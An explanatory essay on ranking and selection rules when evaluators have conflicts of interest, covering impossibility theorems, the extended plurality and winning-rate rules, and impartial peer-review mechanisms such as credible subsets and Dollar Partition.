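Members of a hiring committee are not candidates, but they may still misreport their rankings to bring the final ranking closer to their own. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, measures closeness by the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. An evaluator whose honest ranking is A B C prefers B A C (distance one) to C A B (distance two). A rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can reduce the distance between their honest ranking and the final one by lying.

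Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule satisfies pairwise unanimity and treats all evaluators alike when there are at least five candidates and an even number of evaluators, or four candidates and a number of evaluators divisible by four. Such rules exist for three or fewer candidates, including the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the reports. A computer search established the two smallest cases of the impossibility, and Lederer extends them to larger numbers by induction. The shortest human-readable proof found covers about 200 sets of reports, so Eberl and Lederer (2026) also published a proof that a computer can check starting from the axioms.

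Lederer also calculates how much an evaluator can gain by lying, counting the pairs of candidates on which the result agrees with her honest ranking. With ten candidates, lying under the Kemeny rule can multiply this number by at least 35 in the worst case. Ordering candidates by the worst place that anyone gives them limits the factor to eight. The Kemeny rule does satisfy a weaker condition for any number of candidates: an evaluator who lies can never get a result that falls between her honest ranking and the result of honest voting.

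Impartiality alone conflicts with pairwise unanimity, whereas strategyproofness conflicts with it only when combined with another condition, such as treating all evaluators alike. Neither strategyproofness nor impartiality implies the other. A rule that copies one evaluator's ranking is strategyproof and pairwise unanimous, but it isn't impartial if she is also a candidate. The rule with three decisive agents is impartial but not strategyproof. In the six-agent example, B's honest ranking, C A B D E F, led to a result that contradicted it on four pairs. If B had submitted A B C D E F instead, the result would have contradicted B's honest ranking on only two pairs, and B would have been second either way.

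## What goes wrong when conflicted evaluations are left out of a ranking?

Many groups require less than impartiality. They delete the marks evaluators give to themselves or to candidates they have ties to, then rank everyone on the remaining marks. This satisfies interest exclusion, but it can rank B above A even when every evaluator, including B, thinks A is better.

Ng and Sun (2003), in *Exclusion of self evaluations in peer ratings*, identified this problem. It arises with the following marks from three agents:

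| | for A | for B |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 10 | 9 |
| from B | 6 | 5 |
| from C | 6 | 5 |
| average of all marks | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| average without self-marks | 6 | 7 |

All the agents mark honestly, but A marks about four points more generously than the others. Once the self-marks are removed, A's generosity helps B but not A. In a group of n agents, someone who marks g points more generously than a colleague loses g/(n − 1) points relative to that colleague. In the example this is two points, which is more than A's one-point lead. The effect shrinks as the group grows. If the additional agents marked as C does, A and B would tie in a group of five, and A would be ahead in a group of six.

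Ng and Sun prove, in two versions, that no ranking method that excludes self-marks can meet every condition on a short, reasonable list. The list includes monotonicity, neutrality between candidates and weak unanimity, a mild form of the principle that a unanimous opinion should prevail. They discuss several repairs and consider none ideal, but think some would be acceptable in most practical cases.

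Ohseto (2013) reports in *Mechanism Design in Economic Environments* that unanimity and monotonicity still conflict when the rule may treat evaluators differently and the choice of marks is somewhat limited. If the choice is extremely limited, adding up the marks satisfies both conditions.

A short calculation shows why the choice of marks matters. Suppose that n agents give whole marks from 0 to m, and that all of them put A above B. Each of the n − 2 other agents gives A at least one point more than B. B gives A at least 1, since B's mark for itself is lower, and A gives B at most m − 1. Without self-marks, A's total is therefore ahead by at least

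(n − 2) + 1 − (m − 1) = n − m.

If every agent marks A above B on a scale from 0 to 10, eleven agents are enough to guarantee that A stays ahead of B when self-marks are ignored. With three to ten agents, no rule that ignores self-marks can always preserve a unanimous opinion, because the remaining marks can form a cycle.

### Unanimous opinions can be circular

Ando, Ohara and Yamamoto (2003), in *Impossibility Theorems on Mutual Evaluation*, studied groups whose members rank everyone but themselves. Suppose three agents submit these rankings:

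| Agent | Ranks first | Ranks second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only agent 3 can compare 1 and 2, and puts 2 above 1. Only agent 1 can compare 2 and 3, and puts 3 above 2. Only agent 2 can compare 1 and 3, and puts 1 above 3. These judgments form a cycle, so no ranking can respect all three.

In an ordinary election, majority opinions can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Unanimous opinions cannot, because each voter ranks all the candidates and would have to hold the circular opinion herself. When no evaluator may judge all the candidates, even unanimous opinions can be circular, because no single evaluator has to compare every pair in the circle.

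The same kind of cycle can occur in a group of any size. With four agents, suppose agent 1 ranks the others 4 3 2 from best to worst, agent 2 ranks them 1 4 3, agent 3 ranks them 2 1 4, and agent 4 ranks them 3 2 1. Agents 3 and 4 are the only ones who can compare 1 and 2, and both rank 2 above 1. The agents who can make the other comparisons also unanimously rank 3 above 2, 4 above 3, and 1 above 4.

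This pattern also explains the limit of ten agents on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten agents can mark their nine colleagues in a circular pattern using only the marks 1 to 9. Each agent could have given itself a 0 or a 10, so the deleted self-marks might have made opinion unanimous on any given link in the circle. A rule that does not use those marks would have to respect every link.

These circles are rare if each agent ranks all its colleagues. If every ranking were equally likely, a circle of unanimous opinions would occur in a quarter of cases with three agents, one in 216 with four and about one in 330,000 with five. Real colleagues probably agree more than random rankings do, which should make circles even rarer. A group could follow every unanimous comparison when they are consistent and declare a tie when they form a circle. The generous-marker problem matters more in practice, because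 a single agent who uses the marking scale differently from the others can cause it.

### What a fully neutral evaluator changes

*Social Welfare Functions with Voters Qualifications* (Okumura, 2023) extends the result to other interest structures with at least three candidates, where every pair has at least one evaluator entitled to compare them. The rule must produce a ranking whatever the evaluators' opinions are, and the ranking may contain ties.

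Two of Okumura's propositions use Arrow's independence condition, under which the order of A and B depends only on how the evaluators entitled to compare them rank them. The third also uses a weaker form of pairwise unanimity, under which the ranking may tie A and B but must not put B above A if every entitled evaluator puts A above B.

1. If a rule satisfies pairwise unanimity and independence, some fully neutral evaluator is a dictator. Whenever that evaluator puts one candidate above another, the ranking does too.
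2. A rule that satisfies pairwise unanimity exists if and only if at least one evaluator is fully neutral.
3. If no evaluator is fully neutral, any rule that satisfies weak pairwise unanimity and independence ties all the candidates, whatever the evaluators report.

In the second proposition, pairwise unanimity is possible when one evaluator is fully neutral, because the rule can copy that evaluator's ranking. If no evaluator is fully neutral, each has at least one candidate they may not judge, and Okumura uses these missing judgments to build a circle like the one above.

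The dictator in the first proposition must be fully neutral. Suppose an evaluator who may not judge Z could decide every comparison she is entitled to make. If she puts X above Y, then X must finish above Y. But if everyone entitled to judge Z puts Y above Z and Z above X, pairwise unanimity requires Y to finish above Z and Z above X, so Y must finish above X, which is a contradiction.

In *Social Welfare Function for Restricted Preference Domain*, Ohbo, Tsurutani and colleagues give the example of pupils who rank their classmates to choose a relay team. The pupils' rankings may be circular, so a teacher who ranks the whole class joins them. This removes the contradiction, but under independence and pairwise unanimity, the teacher's ranking overrides everyone else's.

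The third proposition follows from the circular case. Weak pairwise unanimity ranks each candidate at least as high as the one before it, all the way around the circle, so they must all tie. By independence, any two candidates must also tie in every other case where the entitled evaluators agree on their order. If everyone moves a candidate C below any two others, A and B, then A and B each tie with C and therefore with each other. Moving C cannot have affected the order of A and B, so they were already tied.

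Dropping unanimity does not help a peer group that insists on independence. Ando and colleagues replace unanimity with the requirement that no pair of agents has a fixed result, such as one always finishing above the other or the two always tying. They prove that no rule satisfies both this requirement and independence when agents rank everyone but themselves.

### Adjusting the marks

To correct for generous markers, a group could subtract each evaluator's average from the marks they give. Suppose that in the first example A gives C a 7 and B gives C a 4. The marks A gives then average 8, B's average 5 and C's average 5.5. After the adjustment, A has +1 from B and +0.5 from C, an average of 0.75. B has +1 from A and −0.5 from C, an average of 0.25, so A is ahead again.

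If A gives C a 3 instead, the average mark A gives falls to 6 and B's adjusted mark from A rises to +3. This raises B's average to 1.25, so B overtakes A even though all three still think A is better. The adjustment corrects for A's generosity, but A now loses because A has a low opinion of C.

In *Using the method of Normalisation for mapping group marks to individual marks*, Chowdhury (2019) argues that adjustments of this kind in student group work don't account for how people behave and are complicated to use. The first objection matters more here, since A could regain first place by giving C a higher mark.

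Another option is to keep the self-evaluations and correct for their bias. Ruan, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Are We Ranking Fairly?*, propose a statistical model that uses self-rankings and estimates how far people favour themselves on average. This keeps information that deletion throws away, but it lets agents' opinions of themselves affect their own places, so it does not satisfy interest exclusion. Agents who know how the model works may also still have a reason to exaggerate.

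### Using ranks and giving up independence

Using ranks instead of marks removes differences in how generous agents are and how widely they space their marks. When agents rank their n − 1 colleagues under the Borda rule, first place gets n − 2 points and last place gets none.

If every agent other than A and B ranks A above B, their rankings give A a lead of at least n − 2 points over B. The rankings by A and B themselves can reduce that lead by at most n − 2 points, which happens when A ranks B first and B ranks A last. B can therefore tie with A but not beat A. In the three-agent circle, every agent has one point, and a three-way tie seems sensible because the opinions are so symmetrical.

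In *Aggregating Incomplete Rankings*, Okumura (2024) credits Ohseto (2007) with showing that the Borda rule satisfies weak pairwise unanimity when agents rank everyone but themselves. The Borda rule avoids the three-way tie in other cases because it violates independence. If an evaluator who ranks A above B moves C from below both to between them, A gains a point relative to B, although nobody has changed their opinion of which of the two is better.

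Giving up Arrow's independence condition is a reasonable sacrifice. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from accounting for how strongly people prefer one candidate to another. He proposes a weaker version and shows that only the Borda rule satisfies it together with several other common requirements. But ranking a candidate C between A and B is only a rough sign that an evaluator strongly prefers A to B, because the evaluator may place C there to help A.

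The Borda rule's protection also depends on every evaluator ranking the same number of colleagues. When evaluators have ties to different numbers of candidates, those with fewer ties rank more candidates and so award more points in total, and a candidate with many ties receives points from fewer evaluators. Averaging a candidate's points corrects for the number of evaluators, but not for differences between their lists.

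### Pairs that nobody can compare

Okumura's three propositions assume that at least one evaluator judges both candidates in every pair. In Okumura's example where this assumption fails, two evaluators judge only candidates 1 and 2, and two others judge only 3 and 4. A rule can follow one evaluator for the first pair and another for the second, which satisfies pairwise unanimity and independence without a dictator. But no evaluator has compared candidates from different pairs, so a complete ranking would have to combine the pairs arbitrarily.

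Evaluators' opinions can be circular even when some comparisons are missing. For example, four evaluators might between them rank 1 above 2, 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1, although nobody compares 1 with 3 or 2 with 4.

*Aggregating Incomplete Rankings* identifies exactly when a rule can avoid the problem. It uses a graph in which each candidate is a point and a line joins two candidates if at least one evaluator can compare them. A rule can satisfy pairwise unanimity if and only if, for every closed loop in the graph, some evaluator can judge all the candidates on it. Requiring independence as well does not change this condition. Also avoiding a dictator requires that no loop pass through every candidate.

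In one of Okumura's examples, three panels judge seven candidates: the first judges 1 to 4, the second 4 to 6, and the third 6 and 7. The rule uses the ranking of one member from each panel: 2 4 1 3, 5 6 4 and 7 6. One ranking consistent with all three is 2 5 7 6 4 1 3. Nobody has compared 2, 5 and 7 with one another, so their order at the top is arbitrary. The rule has no overall dictator, but the other panel members' rankings have no effect.

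Okumura also counts the possible structures for very small groups, assuming that each evaluator can judge at least two candidates:

| Evaluators | Candidates | No rule satisfies pairwise unanimity | Independence requires a dictator | Both conditions possible without a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 37 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 36 | 175 | 45 |
| 3 | 4 | 371 | 331 | 629 |

The six impossible structures in the first row are those in which each evaluator judges a different pair, as in the three-agent circle. The counts weight every structure equally, so they are a poor guide to how often real groups face the problem. Nobody is fully neutral in a peer group where everybody is a candidate, but in the research-fund committee that Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues describe, six of the eight members had no tie to any applicant.

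A committee like that can satisfy pairwise unanimity without a dictator if it gives up independence. It could apply the Borda rule to the rankings of its six neutral members alone. If every entitled evaluator puts A above B, all six do, so A finishes ahead. But the committee would ignore the other two members' opinions of nearly twenty applicants because each member had a tie to one applicant. It would also violate the no-power-game property, because an applicant could rise by acquiring a tie to a hostile evaluator, which would remove that evaluator's entire ranking.

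## Can a ranking rule stay fair when evaluators have ties to several candidates?

*Accountable Voting* grew out of a research-fund committee in which two of the eight members had ties to applicants. The committee needed a complete ranking because the fund had not settled its budget, so nobody knew how many grants there would be. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues recall in slides from August 2023 that nobody on the committee knew what a good voting rule would be.

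Candidates may seek out ties if a rule rewards them for it, as a rule that counted only the six neutral members could have done. To study this, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues treat the record of ties as an input to the rule, alongside the rankings. Their paper is still unpublished, and details may have changed since the 2023 version, because Takako Fujiwara-Greve's web page listed it in October 2025 as a draft last revised that March.

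### Two requirements and a rule that meets them

The interest structure is a table with a row for each evaluator and a column for each candidate. An entry is 0 if the evaluator has a verifiable tie to the candidate and 1 if not. An evaluator may have ties to any number of candidates, but for every pair of candidates, at least one evaluator must have no tie to either. Each evaluator must rank the candidates with no two level, but the final ranking may place candidates level.

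Conflict-of-interest exclusion works the same way when an evaluator has ties to several candidates, but it also discards her view of how those candidates compare with one another.

Under the no-power-game property, if one more evaluator acquires a tie to candidate X and nothing else changes, anyone who was ahead of X must stay ahead, and anyone who was level with X must not fall behind. Candidates then have no reason to cultivate evaluators instead of improving their work. X can still fall in the ranking if that evaluator was a supporter.

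An extension of plurality voting meets both requirements. Each evaluator gives one point to their favourite among the candidates they have no tie to. Their opinions about candidates they do have ties to never enter the count, so the rule satisfies interest exclusion. If an evaluator acquires a tie to X, their point moves to another candidate if X was their favourite and otherwise stays where it is, so X does not gain on anyone.

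### When all the neutral evaluators agree

The extended plurality rule can pass over a candidate whom every neutral evaluator puts first. The slides give this example, with the candidates renamed:

| Evaluators | Have a tie to | Ranking of the candidates they may judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A B C |
| 2 | B | A C |
| 3, 4 and 5 | A | B C |

In the example, B wins with three points to A's two, although all five evaluators think A is best. Evaluators 1 and 2, the only ones neutral towards A, put A first. Evaluators 3, 4 and 5 are connected to A, so the rule has to ignore their preference for A and gives their points to B.

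Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues therefore consider unanimity among neutral evaluators. This requires that X finish alone in first place if every evaluator neutral towards X ranks X first among the candidates they may judge. Two candidates cannot both qualify, because some evaluator is neutral towards both and can rank only one first. The requirement is weaker than pairwise unanimity, which Okumura showed to be impossible when no evaluator is fully neutral.

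Even so, no rule can satisfy both this requirement and the no-power-game property. Suppose no evaluator has ties to any candidate, evaluators 1 and 2 rank the candidates A B C, and evaluator 3 ranks them B A C.

- **Give evaluator 3 a tie to A.** Everyone still neutral towards A puts A first, so A must finish alone in first place. Acquiring a tie must not have helped A, so A must have been alone in first place all along.
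- **Give evaluators 1 and 2 a tie to B instead.** Only evaluator 3 is now neutral towards B, and puts B first. By the same reasoning, B must have been alone in first place all along.

The general proof gives candidate X's critics ties to X one at a time:

1. Suppose a fully neutral evaluator puts X first, but Y finishes level with X or ahead.
2. Some evaluator neutral towards X must then prefer somebody else, since otherwise unanimity would put X alone in first place. Give that evaluator a tie to X. By the no-power-game property, Y stays level or ahead.
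3. Repeat until everyone still neutral towards X puts X first. This takes at most n − 1 rounds with n evaluators, because the fully neutral evaluator from step 1 never needs a tie. Unanimity now puts X alone in first place, which contradicts step 2.

The favourite of any fully neutral evaluator must therefore win outright. This is impossible if no evaluator has ties to any candidate and two evaluators have different favourites.

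Unanimity is usually a mild requirement because a whole group has to agree, but here the group can be a single neutral evaluator if everyone else has a tie. A committee might reasonably refuse to let that one person decide the winner. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues suspect that the no-power-game property, rather than unanimity, is too strong, because it also conflicts with other requirements.

### Candidates whom a majority would reject

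A pairwise-majority loser is a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison, counting only the evaluators entitled to compare the two candidates. The requirement that such a candidate never finish first, even jointly, goes back to Jean-Charles de Borda in the 1780s. Plurality voting violates it even when no evaluator has ties to any candidate. If three of seven evaluators rank the candidates A B C, two rank them B C A and two rank them C B A, then A wins with three first-place votes, although the other four evaluators rank A below both B and C.

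Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for committees of three or more evaluators, no rule can satisfy the no-power-game property and interest exclusion, never rank a pairwise-majority loser first, and give every candidate a chance. A candidate has a chance if, under every interest structure, some set of evaluators' rankings leads the rule to place that candidate first or tied for first.

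To see why, suppose every evaluator but one has a tie to X. Some set of rankings must put X first. By interest exclusion, X stays first if the evaluators with ties move X to the bottom of their rankings. With three or more evaluators, X is then a pairwise-majority loser, so if all the ties are removed, another candidate must finish ahead of X. Restoring the ties cannot help X, so X could not have been first.

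Their third theorem needs only two of these requirements, but it assumes that there are at least two more evaluators than candidates. In that case, no rule can both satisfy the no-power-game property and keep pairwise-majority losers out of first place. With three candidates and five evaluators, the proof uses this case:

| Evaluator | May judge | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | A |
| 2 | B only | B |
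| 3 | C only | C |
| 4 | all three | A B C |
| 5 | all three | C B A |

At least one candidate must come first or joint first. Suppose it is A. If evaluators 2 and 3 had no tie to A and ranked A below B and C respectively, A would lose to both B and C by two votes to one. As a pairwise-majority loser, A would have to finish behind another candidate. Restoring the two evaluators' ties to A cannot improve A's place, so A cannot have come first. The same argument rules out B and C.

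This theorem does not apply to the research-fund committee because the committee had fewer members than applicants. The other two theorems do apply, unless the organisers can restrict who has ties to whom.

### Keeping most evaluators neutral

The no-power-game property no longer conflicts with unanimity among neutral evaluators if, for every pair of candidates, more than half of the evaluators are neutral towards both. Under the extended plurality rule, a candidate whom all the neutral evaluators put first then gets more than half of all the points and so wins outright. The rule also satisfies interest exclusion.

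The conflict remains if the organisers guarantee only that half of the evaluators are neutral towards every pair of candidates. Suppose half favour A and half favour B. If B's supporters are given ties to A, the guarantee still holds, and unanimity among the neutral evaluators requires A to win. The no-power-game property then means that A must have won before the ties existed. But giving A's supporters ties to B instead shows that B must have won, which is a contradiction. This argument fails when more than half must stay neutral, because the ties it needs would break that condition.

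The committee of eight would have met the condition, which requires five neutral members for every pair of applicants. There were six even for the two applicants with connections, but two more ties between those applicants and neutral members could have reduced the number to four.

Organisers cannot always arrange such a committee, because they often choose it before they know who will apply, and experts in a field tend to know the people in it. They can still make one more likely, and Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues suggest that universities may require outside members on doctoral committees for this reason.

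The conflict over pairwise-majority losers is harder to remove. If there are at least twice as many evaluators as candidates, it persists even when all but four evaluators are neutral on each pair of candidates. With 20 candidates and 40 evaluators, for example, 36 evaluators can be neutral on each pair. The proof uses rankings in which every pairwise comparison is even. Each candidate also has ties to two evaluators who privately rank that candidate last. Removing those two ties from whichever candidate comes first makes that candidate a pairwise-majority loser.

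Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues call this finding striking, but the loser in their construction loses each comparison by two votes out of 40, so putting that candidate first would do little harm. A more serious problem is that the plurality rule can choose a candidate whom most of the committee puts last, even when everyone is neutral.

### The winning-rate rule

As another remedy, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues propose weakening the no-power-game property. Their weaker version applies only when the evaluator who acquires a tie to X had put X first among the candidates that evaluator could judge. They argue that a candidate could more easily form a tie with an admirer than with a critic.

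This version is compatible with interest exclusion, unanimity among neutral evaluators and keeping pairwise-majority losers out of first place. The rule that satisfies them all, the winning-rate rule, is a version of the Borda rule that treats each evaluator's ranking as a set of head-to-head contests. Let Nᵢ be the set of candidates to whom evaluator i has no tie. For a candidate x in Nᵢ, let

wᵢ(x) = (candidates in Nᵢ that i ranks below x) − (candidates in Nᵢ that i ranks above x).

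If i has a tie to x, wᵢ(x) is zero. The winning rate of x is

Σᵢ wᵢ(x) / Σᵢ (|Nᵢ| − 1),

where |Nᵢ| is the number of candidates in Nᵢ and the sum below the line includes only evaluators neutral towards x. The rate is therefore a candidate's wins minus losses, divided by the total number of contests. It runs from −1 for someone who loses them all to 1 for someone who wins them all. A 2013 book by Langville and Meyer uses the same formula to rate American football teams.

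It is easy to see why the rule works:

- A candidate whom all the neutral evaluators put first has a rate of 1. Everybody else has lost to that candidate at least once, so nobody else can reach 1.
- Every win for one candidate is a loss for another, so wins minus losses add up to zero across the candidates. The leader therefore cannot have more losses than wins, but a pairwise-majority loser always does.
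- If an evaluator who put X first acquires a tie to X, X's record loses nothing but wins. The other candidates on that evaluator's list each lose one defeat from their records. X's position can only get worse.

Dividing by the number of contests is essential. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues illustrate this with ten evaluators and three candidates. Evaluator 1 has no ties to any candidate and ranks A first, B second and C third. The other nine each have a tie to A and rank B above C.

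| Candidate | Evaluators | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9/11 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 11 | −11 | −1 |

B would win on wins minus losses, simply because more evaluators could judge B. The winning-rate rule puts A first.

### Should one evaluator be enough?

A thus wins on the opinion of one person, while ten people have judged B. This result is more defensible than it looks, because all ten of B's wins are over C. The only evaluator who has compared A with B prefers A, so the admissible opinions give no reason to think B is better. Any rule that satisfies unanimity among neutral evaluators must put A first here. It would also be harsh to mark A down for having worked with nine of the ten people qualified to judge.

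The objection to the winning rate is that it ignores how many opinions it is based on, and a single opinion can easily be wrong. A candidate with two wins and no losses ranks above one with ten wins and one loss. A committee could correct for this by adding one drawn contest to every candidate's record, as statisticians do when they pull estimates from small samples towards the average. A's rate would fall to 2/3 and B's to 3/4, so B would win. But the rule would then violate unanimity among neutral evaluators.

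A candidate can also create the shortage of evaluators. Suppose that all nine evaluators with ties privately rank the candidates in the order B, C, A. If they had been neutral, B would have had a rate of 0.9, C −0.1 and A −0.8. A moves from last place to first by acquiring nine ties. The weaker no-power-game property allows this because none of the nine put A first.

The winning rate is an average over contests, so a candidate's rate rises when an evaluator who rates them below that average is excluded. If seven evaluators with no ties give a candidate an average rate of 0.5 and the eighth puts them last, their overall rate is about 0.31. A tie to the eighth evaluator excludes that evaluator and raises the rate to 0.5. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues call the weaker property satisfactory, and it may be satisfactory where ties take years to form, as between an adviser and a student. It is less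 convincing where an applicant can create a tie quickly, such as by inviting a known critic to co-author a paper. A committee that uses the rule should at least set a minimum number of neutral evaluators for each candidate and recruit replacements when there are too few.

The rule has another weakness further down the ranking, because a candidate's rate depends on the strength of the other candidates on each evaluator's list. Suppose that evaluator 1 has no ties and ranks four candidates in the order A, B, C, D, while four other evaluators have ties to both A and B and rank C above D. A has a rate of 1, B has 1/3, C has 3/7 and D has −1. C finishes ahead of B because C had four extra contests against the weakest candidate, although the only evaluator who compared B with C preferred B. Unanimity among neutral evaluators doesn't prevent this, since it protects only first place. For a fund that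 pays grants down a list until the money runs out, the order lower down may matter more than who comes first.

### Which rule suits the research fund?

In their slides, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues recommend the extended plurality rule when organisers can choose the committee suitably, and the winning-rate rule otherwise. The research-fund committee met the condition for plurality, but its eight members could have given points to at most eight of the twenty applicants, leaving at least twelve tied at zero. Such a ranking would have been of little use because the fund didn't yet know how many grants it could afford.

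The winning-rate rule would have given a much fuller ranking, and its weaknesses would have been small with so few connections. With twenty applicants, each of the two with a connection would have had 132 contests and everyone else 150, so no rate would have depended on one or two opinions. The rule would also have used the two connected members' rankings of the other nineteen applicants. However, an applicant might have gained from a connection to a sceptical member.

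### Helping a candidate by marking down rivals

Neither rule stops an evaluator from helping a candidate indirectly. Suppose a professor has a tie to A and thinks B is better than C. A second evaluator ranks the candidates B A C, and a third ranks them A B C. Under the winning-rate rule, B has a rate of 0.6 and A has 0.5, so B wins. If the professor instead ranks C above B, B's rate falls to 0.2 and A wins, even though the rule ignores her opinion of A. The original committee's protocol had the same weakness, since a member who left the room for one applicant could come back and criticise the others.

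To close this gap, the rule would have to prevent an evaluator's report from changing the position in the ranking of any candidate they have a tie to. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues leave open what such a rule could achieve. In a peer group where each agent's only tie is to itself, this requirement is ordinary impartiality, which no rule can combine with pairwise unanimity. Additional ties can only make the requirement stricter.

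Interest exclusion may discard too much information. An adviser with two former students among the applicants may know better than anyone which is stronger, and may have no reason to favour either. A rule could count her ranking of the two against each other while ignoring how she ranks them against everyone else. It could also treat ties as a matter of degree, using a table that gives a distant co-author a weight between 0 and 1. Nobody has yet worked out which axioms such rules would satisfy.

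The table records only verifiable ties, so an evaluator with a secret friendship counts as neutral and is included in the majority of neutral evaluators that protects the plurality rule.

### Jurors with favourites

Other researchers have studied how to get honest opinions from biased jurors. Okumura cites several papers by Amorós, beginning with a 2002 article with Corchón and Moreno on awarding scholarships, and a 2014 paper by Adachi on jurors who have favourites. The organiser designs a game by deciding what each juror may say and how the answers determine the result. The aim is for the deserving candidate to win in equilibrium, when every juror is doing the best they can for themselves given what the others do.

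Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues describe a 2020 paper by Amorós in which each expert has a true evaluation of the candidates and a possibly biased preference about who should win. Amorós asks whether a game can always select the candidate whom a majority of the experts, or all of them, support in their true evaluations.

A successful game would do more than an accountable voting rule, because it would also address a juror's motive to mark down a favourite's rivals. But its success depends on whether jurors work out their best responses and whether the organiser has a correct model of their biases. If a juror miscalculates, or has a bias the organiser did not foresee, the wrong candidate may win. Interest exclusion and the no-power-game property hold whatever the evaluators want and however well they reason. They also make the result easier to explain to a rejected applicant. Fujiwara-Greve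 and colleagues add that the applicant and his adviser can stay on good terms, because the committee did not count the adviser's opinion of him.

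## How do impartial rules work in peer review, and what do they cost?

Most of the rules described so far assume that every agent has an opinion of every other. But a scientist reviewing for a conference or funding agency reads only a handful of submissions, and the organisers may accept dozens or hundreds. Reviewers also disagree a great deal. At the 2014 meeting of NIPS, a machine learning conference, two committees independently reviewed the same tenth of the submissions. Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) note in *PEERNOMINATION* that the committees agreed on less than half of the papers accepted.

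With so few reviews, no rule can reliably find the best submissions. *Impartial Peer Review* (Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, 2015) therefore compares impartial rules with an ordinary rule that accepts the k submissions with the highest average marks, and it assumes that every reviewer is honest. This assumption favours the ordinary rule, which real reviewers might manipulate because it isn't impartial.

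### The National Science Foundation pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) normally bars scientists from a panel that is considering their own proposals. But in 2013 its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme tried having each applicant rank seven competing proposals. A proposal's score was its average number of Borda points, from six for first place to none for last. Applicants also earned a small bonus for their own proposal if their ranking resembled the combined ranking of the same proposals. Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari had designed the method in 2009 for allocating telescope time.

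Kurokawa and colleagues note that applicants could often improve their chances by ranking strong competitors low. Moving a rival from first place to last cuts the rival's average score by 6/7 of a point, a seventh of the whole scale. The bonus slightly discourages this but creates another problem. Mattei and colleagues compare the bonus to Keynes's beauty contest, in which people do best by predicting what others will say instead of giving their own opinion.

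The NSF's announcement said that the method was based on mechanism design, the theory of making rules for people who pursue their own interests. Kurokawa and colleagues object that it had no theoretical guarantees. Their criticism shows that applicants could have manipulated the pilot, but not that anyone did. Mattei and colleagues call the pilot's results encouraging.

Leaving the bonus aside, lying could move an applicant past at most seven rivals, because the applicant's ranking affected no one else's average. *Strategyproof Peer Selection* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) reports that the pilot received 131 proposals. If about a fifth of them won grants, moving up seven places would have mattered a great deal to anyone just below the cut-off.

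### A lottery among credible proposals

The credible subset method, proposed by Kurokawa and colleagues, uses this limit on what one applicant can do:

1. Each applicant marks m other proposals, and each proposal receives m marks.
2. Find the k proposals with the highest averages.
3. Add any other proposal whose owner could have reached the top k by giving zero to everything they reviewed. The enlarged pool contains s "credible" proposals, and s is never more than k + m.
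4. With probability s/(k + m), fund k proposals drawn at random from the pool. Otherwise fund nobody.

Applicants cannot get themselves into the pool or out of it, because membership depends on where they would finish if they had given only zeros. They can change how many others are in the pool, but this doesn't affect their own chance of a grant, which is

s/(k + m) × k/s = k/(k + m).

Every proposal that the ordinary rule would have funded keeps this chance, so the method guarantees at least k/(k + m) of the ordinary rule's expected total score. The 2013 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence accepted 413 papers and asked for fewer than ten reviews per person, so the method would have guaranteed about 98 per cent there. With 25 grants and seven reviews per person, it guarantees 78 per cent. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no impartial rule can do noticeably better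 in large groups when k = m².

The chance of funding nobody is highest when only the top k proposals are credible. With 25 grants and seven reviews, it can reach 7/32, or 22 per cent, which few funding agencies would accept. The organisers can avoid this by keeping each proposal's chance of funding the same and varying the number of grants. If exactly 25 proposals are credible, they could fund 19 or 20 of them at random, although that leaves five or six grants unawarded. Kurokawa and colleagues also suggest always funding k proposals from the pool, which gives applicants only a slight reason to lie.

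In simulations by Aziz and colleagues, the credible subset rule did slightly better than the other impartial rules when it selected anyone, but it selected nobody so often that the researchers found it hard to compare with the others.

### Sharing places between clusters

A partition mechanism normally gives each group a fixed number of places, so it chooses badly when most of the strong candidates happen to be in one group. Dollar Partition, introduced by Aziz and colleagues, lets the reviews decide how many places each group gets. It borrows the idea of dividing a dollar impartially:

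1. Divide the agents into clusters of nearly equal size.
2. Each agent reviews m agents from other clusters and divides one dollar among them.
3. Each cluster's share of all the dollars determines its share of the k places, rounded up to a whole number.
4. The places in each cluster go to the members who received the most money.

Suppose 18 agents in three clusters compete for six places. The first cluster gives all its money to the second, and the other two give all of theirs to the first. The first cluster then has 12 of the 18 dollars and gets four places, the second gets two, and the third gets none. A fixed partition would have given each cluster two places.

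The rule is impartial because agents always divide exactly one dollar among the other clusters and give nothing to their own, so they cannot change how many places their own cluster gets or how its members rank. But since the rule rounds up, it can select more than k agents, though the number of extra winners is always less than the number of clusters.

Ordinary rounding would produce exactly k winners but let agents manipulate the result. A's division of a dollar between two others could determine whether A's cluster received the last place. Exact Dollar Partition, which Aziz and co-authors published in 2019, rounds by lottery instead. If a cluster has earned 4.3 places, it should get five with probability 0.3 and four otherwise, whatever the other clusters have earned. The lottery coordinates the rounding across clusters so that exactly k agents win.

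Aziz and colleagues simulated a competition with 130 proposals, 25 places and five clusters, using honest reviewers whose rankings were noisy copies of one true order. The ordinary rule selected all of the best 11 proposals every time. With ten or fifteen reviews per proposal, Dollar Partition selected at least ten of them in each of 1,000 runs, and the fixed partition at least nine. Of the best 26, Dollar Partition always selected at least 20, while the fixed partition selected as few as 17. With five reviews or fewer, the fixed partition was slightly better on average. Because all the reviewers were honest, these figures measure how much accuracy is lost by using an impartial rule, but not how much is gained by preventing manipulation.

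### Judging each proposal separately

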